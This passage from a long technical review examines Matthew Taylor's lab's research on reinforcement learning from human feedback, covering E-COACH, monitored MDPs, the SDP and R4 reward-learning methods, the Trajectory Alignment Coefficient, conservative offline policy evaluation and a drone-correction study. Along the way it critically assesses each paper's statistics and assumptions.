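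Shah and colleagues' fix, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t of an episode by γ^t, so later feedback counts for less. It also keeps a running total of the directions ∇π/π from every earlier step in the episode, so feedback can affect the decisions that led up to it. They prove that E-COACH converges under three kinds of feedback: the task's one-step reward, a 1 or 0 for whether the action matches the trainer's intended policy, and the advantage.

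Their abstract describes COACH as potentially sub-optimal under all three feedback schemes, but in the body of the paper they accept the 2017 argument that COACH should converge under advantage feedback, the kind it was designed for. The flaw matters when a trainer gives another kind, which is fairly likely because nobody can choose a trainer's habits in advance. The proofs still assume that the trainer follows one of the three schemes consistently, and the dog experiment gives some reason to doubt that.

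### When the supervisor leaves the room

COACH can treat silence as "no change" because it has no reward function to maximise. An agent that does have one needs another way to handle a missing reward. If a human supervisor goes home, for example, the task stays the same, but the agent can no longer observe its reward.

*Monitored Markov decision processes* (Mon-MDPs), which Parisi and colleagues introduced in 2024, describe this situation by adding a second process, the monitor. The environment produces a reward at every step, and the monitor either shows it to the agent or returns the symbol ⊥, meaning "unobserved". The agent has to maximise the true rewards, including those it never sees. The monitor has its own states, actions and penalties. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent can press a button to switch monitoring on, but receives a penalty while it is on. Mon-MDPs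 differ from the better-known partially observable MDPs, where the hidden part is the state of the environment, as *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) explains.

An agent may never be able to see some rewards. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, which Taylor co-wrote, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) have the agent assume the worst about those rewards. Suppose going up leads to gold bars and going right leads to a snake, but the result of going left is permanently hidden. The agent should go up, even if there is a treasure chest on the left.

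Pessimism alone would stop the agent from investigating rewards that are merely hard to see. The algorithm therefore alternates between acting on the pessimistic estimates and trying to observe rewards it has not yet seen. It learned faster than the previous best method on more than four dozen benchmarks, and faster still when the researchers gave it a description of how the monitor worked.

The Mon-MDP formalism assumes a truthful monitor, which shows either the true reward or nothing. Kazemipour and colleagues give the example of a human supervisor who would always give the same rewards if present. The people training the virtual dog did not behave like that, so a Mon-MDP is better suited to describing when a supervisor is absent than how a supervisor judges behaviour.

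### Free lessons from bad behaviour

Taylor's more recent work on feedback mostly splits the problem in two. A program first learns a *reward model*, a function that predicts reward from people's judgements, and an ordinary RL algorithm then maximises the predicted reward. In the most common version a person watches two short clips, A and B, and picks the better one. If R_A and R_B are the total rewards the model predicts for the clips, the probability that the person prefers B is

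P(B over A) = exp(R_B) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

With totals of 1 for A and 2 for B, the predicted probability that a person chooses B is 73%. Training adjusts the model until such probabilities fit the choices people made.

This can take thousands of choices, and the first ones teach very little. A new reward model makes random predictions, so people spend their time telling it that a robot flailing on the floor is doing badly. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, get that lesson without asking anyone. Their method, SDP (Sub-optimal Data Pre-training), has two steps:

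- A randomly acting agent produces 50,000 steps of behaviour. The program labels every step with the lowest possible reward and trains the reward model on the result.
- The learning agent receives the same labelled data and practises briefly, so that its behaviour changes before anyone has to judge it. People then don't waste their answers on more random flailing.

Many of the labels are slightly wrong, since even random behaviour has better and worse moments. The error is small as long as random behaviour is close to the worst possible. In a task where acting at random is fairly safe, the labels could mislead the model.

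Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four existing preference-based algorithms and tested them on nine simulated robot tasks, with a program making the choices. SDP significantly improved either final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and never made either significantly worse. Each combination had two chances to show an improvement, but luck would explain only a few of the 23. The algorithms without SDP also had access to the random data, so the gain comes from how SDP used it.

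They then recruited 16 people, who compared two-second clips of a pole that the agent had to swing up and balance. Seven judged clips of a pendulum, giving 40 choices per algorithm, and twelve judged clips of a pole attached to a cart, giving 48 (three people did both). SDP again significantly beat the algorithm it was built on. The researchers found no significant differences by gender, age or education, but with groups this small they could have detected only very large ones.

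### R4: learning from ratings

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information and, unlike a rating, can't show that both are terrible. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, describes R4 (Ranked Return Regression for RL), in which a person watches one trajectory at a time and rates it, for instance, as bad (0), neutral (1) or good (2).

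An earlier method, rating-based RL (RbRL), also learns from such labels. It divides the scale of predicted returns into fixed bands, one per label, and pushes every trajectory towards the middle of its band. That treats all "good" trajectories as equally good. R4 uses only the order of the labels. At each training step it

1. picks one trajectory from each rating class,
2. uses the reward model to predict each one's return,
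3. ranks the trajectories by these predicted returns, with 0 for the lowest, and
4. compares the ranks with the ratings.

The loss is the mean squared difference,

L = (1/n) Σ (R̂_i − c_i)²,

where n is the number of classes, c_i is the person's rating of trajectory i and R̂_i is its predicted rank. Suppose the ratings are 1, 2 and 0, and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1. The model has correctly put the good trajectory on top but has swapped the neutral and bad ones, so

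L = [(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²] / 3 = 2/3.

Ordinary ranks can't be used to train a neural network, because a small change in the model usually leaves them unchanged, which gives no indication of how to adjust it. R4 therefore uses "soft" ranks, which change smoothly. For example, returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 have ordinary ranks of 1, 0 and 2, while their soft ranks might be 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

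### What the guarantee covers

Kharyal and colleagues prove that the reward functions with the lowest loss are exactly those that put every higher-rated trajectory in the data above every lower-rated one. No correct candidate is lost and no incorrect one gets in. The proof needs three assumptions:

- The person has a fixed reward function and sorts trajectories by it into classes without any noise.
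- The reward model is able to represent that function.
- The soft ranks equal the true ranks. (A second proof relaxes this. With three classes, each rank may be off by up to about 0.45.)

Even then, many different reward functions may order the rated trajectories correctly, and the theorem gives no reason to expect training to find the person's own reward function. The theorem also covers only trajectories that somebody has rated, but an agent trained to seek high predicted reward will try behaviour that nobody has seen.

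The assumption that ratings are noise-free is the least realistic, and a further analysis relaxes it. With noisy ratings, the best predicted rank for a trajectory is its average rating, so R4 can still recover the right order as long as better trajectories get higher ratings on average. In one simulated task, the researchers randomly moved a share of the ratings up or down by one class. R4 with 80% of its ratings disturbed did about as well as RbRL with 10% disturbed. Averaging removes errors like these because they are equally likely to go up or down, but it doesn't remove the errors of a rater whose standards rise as the agent improves, like the people training the dog, because those errors all go the same way.

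### Testing R4 with programs and people

In the main simulated tests, a program rated or compared clips while the agent was learning. These tests compared R4 with RbRL and with three preference-based algorithms, PEBBLE, SURF and QPA. The table gives average final returns over five runs, measured with each task's built-in reward.

| Task | R4 | RbRL | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
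| Walker, walk | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Walker, stand | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah, run | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walk | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped, run | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid, stand | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

R4 has the higher average in 23 of the 24 comparisons, often by a wide margin. It also needed less viewing than the preference-based methods, because the researchers counted each preference as one piece of feedback even though it involves two clips.

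The statistics are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Kharyal and colleagues report that R4 learned significantly faster than all four competing methods in three tasks, but their appendix shows that only the humanoid results meet their significance threshold against all four. They also report significantly higher final returns in four tasks, with p-values that look too small for five runs. For R4 against QPA on "Walker, walk", the published means and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.4 with five runs each, but the paper reports 0.005. The test probably treated many episodes from the same run as independent.

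The simulated rater also made unusually fine distinctions. Early in training on that task, it sorted behaviour into 16 classes, some only 10 points wide on a 1,000-point scale.

Eight people took part in the human study. Seven rated clips of Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a target, and six rated clips of Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward. They chose how many rating classes to use, and used between 4 and 12, sometimes with a single clip in a class. The researchers trained reward models on 100 ratings per person and task. On Reacher, agents trained with R4 scored −27.7, compared with −44.6 for RbRL. On Hopper, they scored 1,410, compared with 724. Both differences were significant. R4 did only slightly better with simulated ratings than with human ones.

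People often gave different ratings to clips with similar built-in rewards. Kharyal and colleagues think this means human ratings capture preferences that the built-in reward misses. They may be right, but they scored the trained agents with the built-in reward, which doesn't measure whether an agent did what its rater wanted. The participants had also read instructions describing good and bad behaviour, which probably brought their ratings closer to the built-in reward.

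Participants reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. This figure comes from at most five people, because the researchers introduced the survey partway through the study and the first three participants never filled it in. No participants compared clips in pairs, so the study can't show that rating clips is easier than comparing them.

### Programs standing in for people

Simulated feedback makes experiments on this scale practical. Testing SDP on 36 combinations took hundreds of training runs, and each session with a person lasted an hour or more. A program can compute judgements from a known reward function without fatigue, and another lab can repeat the experiment exactly.

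A simulated trainer can't reveal anything about people that its programmer didn't already know. One with a fixed reward function would have given all three virtual dogs the same score, and researchers would have missed the finding behind COACH.

Kharyal and colleagues call the shortage of human testing alarming, citing a review in the SDP paper that found fewer than half of preference-based methods had been tried on people other than the authors. For that review, Muslimani and Taylor examined 45 studies from 2012 to 2024, excluding work on language models, and counted 22 with outside participants. (They list one study twice, once as having participants and once as not, so the true share may be exactly half.) Only 41% of those 22 included non-experts. COACH would not count as tested on outsiders either. They trained the scripted dog, but only a co-author trained the robot.

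Taylor had argued for human studies some years earlier. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* (Taylor, Nissen and colleagues, 2021) reports that many studies, including some of the co-authors' own, use partly trained agents in place of people, and that nobody knows how the two differ. A method tuned on agents may therefore need changing for people. The paper also cites earlier research on learning from demonstration, in which non-roboticists interacted with a robot significantly differently from roboticists, and this affected how well some of the algorithms worked.

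Taylor and colleagues built HIPPO Gym, free software that puts an RL experiment on a web page, to make studies with hundreds or thousands of people easy. A participant opens a link, watches the agent play and responds by giving demonstrations, pressing "good" or "bad", clicking on mistakes or changing the speed. The system can start a server when a participant arrives and delete it afterwards, so an idle experiment costs almost nothing. The software includes working examples of TAMER and COACH.

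The lab's later studies had 16 participants for SDP and 8 for R4. In both, human feedback supported the simulated results, which is some evidence that simulation is a reasonable guide for simple tasks with well-instructed raters. But 13 of the 16 and 7 of the 8 had a background in computing or AI, whereas Taylor's 2023 paper recommends this kind of feedback because laypeople can give it.

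## Checking reward functions and deciding when to trust an agent

*Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024), a survey and position paper that Taylor co-wrote, leaves the decision to deploy an agent to experts in the task. It divides a project into development, learning, evaluation and deployment. During evaluation, the experts inspect what the agent has learned and test its limits. They can then deploy it, train it for longer, or go back and change the problem definition.

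The survey argues that RL will not succeed in the real world unless people can understand what agents are doing. An RL specialist comparing two models may want an exhaustive explanation, while an end user needs one short enough not to get in the way. Its running example is a robot finding its way through a forest. If something blocks the robot, a "counterfactual" explanation could show how a different path would have avoided the obstacle. Each explanation covers only one situation, so a person may need many to understand a complex agent. Retzlaff and his co-authors ran no experiments and say some of the techniques they list are not ready for production.

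On Amii's podcast *Approximately Correct*, Taylor said, "I don't want a fully robotic surgeon now." He wants a doctor to supervise the AI's decisions, because the doctor's experience and common knowledge can catch silly mistakes. He also thinks oversight alone isn't enough and that subject matter experts should help design the system from the start, as in his work on power grids.

Taylor's experiments address trust through narrower questions with numerical answers, such as whether the reward function ranks behaviours as a person would and whether a new policy is likely to outperform the one it replaces.

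### Scoring a reward function

A reward function is *misspecified* if an agent can earn high reward without doing what people wanted. This often happens because a reward for finishing the task is easy to write but hard to learn from, so engineers add smaller, more frequent rewards, and the agent finds a way to collect those without finishing the task. Engineers usually check a reward function by training an agent and watching it, but this takes a lot of time and computation, and they can end up tailoring the reward to one algorithm.

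Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, which Taylor co-wrote, check the reward function before training anything. They define *reward alignment* as the extent to which a reward function preserves a person's preferences, and measure it with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). A person ranks some behaviours, a program ranks the same behaviours by their returns, and TAC compares the two rankings pair by pair:

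TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Suppose a self-driving car earns a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A reckless driver who arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes otherwise has an expected return of

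0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4.

The reward function ranks taking a 10% risk of crashing above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. It orders the other five pairs correctly, and without ties the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. To fix the ranking, the designer would have to set the return for a crash below −90. At exactly −90, the two options tie, and the score is 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91.

This reward function ranks safe driving highest, so a designer who checked only the best behaviour would find nothing wrong. But an agent that is still learning can't drive safely yet, and the reward encourages it to take the risk. Some earlier tests could only show whether a reward function was aligned, while others required comparison with a known correct reward function. TAC measures partial alignment and needs only the person's ranking.

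### Changes that leave the score alone

Two reward functions can look different but rank every behaviour identically, and a good score should treat such functions as equal. Muslimani and colleagues prove that TAC does this for two common kinds of change to a reward function.

One is to multiply every reward by the same positive number and add a constant. The other is *potential-based shaping*, which uses any function Φ that assigns a number to each state:

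r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the current state and s′ the next one. If Φ is higher for states nearer the goal, for instance, the agent gets a bonus for approaching it. Over a whole trajectory, the Φ added at one step cancels the Φ subtracted at the next, and only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every trajectory from the same start therefore shifts by the same amount. If two trajectories start in different states, some choice of Φ will reverse their order, so people should compare behaviours that share a start.

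The proofs assume the task never ends. In a task that ends, adding a constant to every reward can change the ranking. In the corridor example, going straight to the charger is worth 6.2, and wandering forever at −1 per step is worth −10. If the designer adds 3 to every reward, wandering is worth 20 and going straight to the charger is worth only 14.3.

### Eleven practitioners, two reward functions at a time

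The researchers tested TAC on 11 people who had done RL research. The task, Hungry-Thirsty, takes place on a 4 × 4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should avoid being hungry for as many of them as possible. It can't eat while thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

A reward function here is only four numbers, but their effect is hard to guess. Agents trained on (−1, −0.05, −0.25, 1) spent an average of 37 steps without hunger, compared with about one for agents trained on (−5, 1.5, 3.25, 5).

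Participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips, that they were told came from an expert, and chose which of two reward functions suited that expert better. They did this with three levels of help. The table shows how often they chose the function that trained better agents, and their average workload on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Information shown | Better function chosen | Workload |
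| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward functions only | 0.65 | 3.19 |
| Reward functions and TAC | 0.93 | 1.96 |
| Reward functions, TAC and a plot of both rankings | 0.95 | 1.83 |

Both kinds of help significantly improved participants' choices and reduced their workload. Without TAC, 55% of participants did no better than chance, although three made perfect choices. Average time roughly halved with TAC, but the difference (p = 0.04) was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These times exclude the work of producing the ranking.

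The researchers generated the ranking from the task's performance measure, the number of steps without hunger, rather than asking an expert. They used the same measure to decide which reward function was better, so TAC was comparing each function with the standard that determined the correct answer. A participant could have done well by always picking the function with the higher score, which a program could do alone. The experiment shows that practitioners struggle to read reward functions and that an accurate score helps them, but a real expert's ranking would contain mistakes and disagreements that this one didn't.

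The score also depends on which trajectories are chosen. Over repeated samples, scores from 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200. With 25 trajectories, the average was 0.93. As with R4's guarantee, even a perfect score applies only to the behaviours that someone ranked.

### The follow-up at Sony AI

Calarina Muslimani, the lead author, continued this work during an internship at Sony AI, in a January 2026 paper without Taylor, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 11 practitioners tuned a reward function with eight adjustable weights for Lunar Lander, a task in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. This time the preferences came from a person, one of the researchers, who watched 148 pairs of clips and picked the better landing in each. Participants saw 15 of these pairs.

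After every change, all participants saw the returns that their weights gave to the trajectories in each pair. Six of them also saw the TAC score. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final weights. Agents from the TAC group landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other group. The TAC group also reported about 30% less workload.

The size of the landing advantage is very uncertain. The standard error for the group without TAC was also 0.20. With five people, that is possible only if one person's weights worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. The reported p-value of 0.042 is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The large effect of TAC is also a little surprising, since people without it could count the agreements themselves on the pairs they saw. Perhaps few of them did so after every change.

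Tuning remained laborious, with an average of 44 adjustments with TAC and 50 without. The researchers therefore trained reward models to maximise the score directly. TAC changes in jumps, like the ordinary ranks that R4 had to soften, so they replaced it with a smooth version called Soft-TAC:

average of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)).

G₁ and G₂ are the predicted returns of the two trajectories, y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 otherwise, and α controls how sharply the function switches between −1 and 1.

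Soft-TAC differs from cross-entropy, the usual loss for training on preferences, mainly in how it treats large errors. Suppose the model ranks a pair opposite to the person's choice, by a margin of 5. The gradient with respect to that margin has a magnitude of 0.99 under cross-entropy but about 0.0002 under Soft-TAC with α = 1, so with Soft-TAC the pair barely affects training. This helps if the person clicked the wrong button, but it could hurt if the person was right.

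On Lunar Lander, Soft-TAC agents landed on the pad 70% of the time and cross-entropy agents 50%, but the difference was not significant. Results on two other simple tasks, using the human ratings collected for R4, weren't significantly different either. Soft-TAC did clearly better in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, where the preferences came from lap times rather than people. Its agents averaged 270.7 seconds per lap, compared with 277.7 for cross-entropy.

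In another racing test, the researchers trained agents on preferences for aggressive or timid driving. The aggressive agents had significantly more collisions and left the track more often, but their driving matched the preferences they were trained on. An aligned reward function can therefore produce dangerous behavior, because alignment means agreement with a particular person, who may want something dangerous.

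### Testing a policy before it runs

A policy can be bad even if its reward function is right. The direct test is to run it, but nobody wants to discover in a chemical plant that a new controller is worse than the old one. Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, estimate the new policy's performance from recordings of the old controller. Their procedure, CEOPL, works as follows:

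1. Collect trajectories from the existing controller and split them into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the new policy on the training set, without running it.
3. Estimate its return from the test set. Repeat the estimate about 2,000 times on random resamples of that set, a technique called bootstrapping.
4. Take the value that 95% of the estimates exceed. If this lower bound is above the existing controller's average return, deploy the new policy. Otherwise go back to step 1.

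Step 3 is difficult because the new policy would have chosen different actions from those recorded. One solution, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to trajectories that the new policy would have been likely to produce. Suppose the old controller chose each recorded action with probability 0.4. In one three-step trajectory with a return of 10, the new policy would have chosen each action with probability 0.8, so the weight is (0.8/0.4)³ = 8. In another three-step trajectory with a return of 0, it would have chosen each action with probability 0.2, so the weight is 0.125. The weighted average return is 9.85, determined almost entirely by the first trajectory. Over 20 steps, the first weight would be about a million, so the method becomes unreliable for long tasks.

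A *model-based* estimator instead learns a simulator from the recordings and runs the new policy in that simulator. The *weighted doubly robust* estimator combines a learned model with importance weights.

The researchers tested all three on two simulated control tasks, where they could check the answers by running the policies. Importance sampling never detected that a new policy was better. The other two did, and in the mountain-car task they accepted one learning algorithm's policy at the fourth round. The test sets were large, though, with 280 trajectories for testing and only 20 for training in each mountain-car round.

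Abdelwahed and colleagues then applied CEOPL to hospital records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, to see whether a learned treatment policy could beat the clinicians' decisions. Importance sampling estimated that the policy was slightly better on average, but its lower bound did not pass. The model-based estimator couldn't capture the patients' complicated condition and showed no improvement. The doubly robust estimator's lower bound passed. The decision to deploy therefore depended on the choice of estimator, and nobody could check which was right without treating patients. The researchers favour the doubly robust estimator for this problem, but say importance sampling may also be reliable because the treatment sequences are short.

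Bootstrapping guarantees the 95% figure only as the amount of test data grows without limit. In the sepsis study, the researchers also reused one test set for every round, which they acknowledge weakens the bound. Even with fresh test data, repeated testing gives a policy that is no better than the old controller more chances to pass, and the procedure stops at the first pass. A policy exactly as good as the old controller has about a 5% chance of passing each test, so over ten independent tests it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. A company using CEOPL would do better to fix the number of tests in advance and make each one stricter.

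### Correcting drones in a simulated airport

Recorded data can't cover every situation, which is one reason to keep a person in charge after deployment. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023; journal version 2025), Islam, Das, Taylor and colleagues tested how well people could direct and correct a group of drones. Despite the title, the environment was a simplified two-dimensional simulation.

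Five defending drones had to get within 10 metres of one intruder to stop it from entering an airport's restricted zone. Defence experts advised on details such as the radar, which missed the intruder 5% of the time. The drones learned from a reward of +1 for stopping the intruder and −1 for letting it through, plus a shaping reward for getting closer.

Eleven people completed the study, most with no experience of drones or defence. In the first round, they directed all five drones by clicking on a map. In the second, they watched trained drones and intervened when they saw a mistake. The researchers collected 500 successful episodes of each kind and used them to help train new agents.

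In the harder of two scenarios, people controlling the drones won 64% of the time and a rule-based program won 53%. Agents that learned without help reached 80%. Full human demonstrations made learning faster, but no faster than the same number of demonstrations from a trained agent. Corrections worked best, and agents that learned from them passed 80% within 1,000 episodes. Unaided agents needed either 3,500 or more than 5,000, as the paper gives different figures in different passages. The corrected episodes also covered more of the airspace than episodes flown by people or agents alone, which may explain the advantage.

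Somebody has to train the first set of drones before anyone can correct them, and the 1,000 episodes don't include that training.

Participants reported significantly less mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration when correcting than when controlling everything, and rated their own performance higher. But everyone did the correcting second, so practice may explain some of the difference.

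Islam and colleagues conclude that people and AI together outperform either alone. Their success rates aren't a direct test of that, because they come from trained agents flying without a person. The evidence for how well the teams did is the participants' rating of their own performance. Taylor's case for a supervising doctor depends on a missing comparison between how often the drones won with a person watching and able to step in and how often the same drones won alone.
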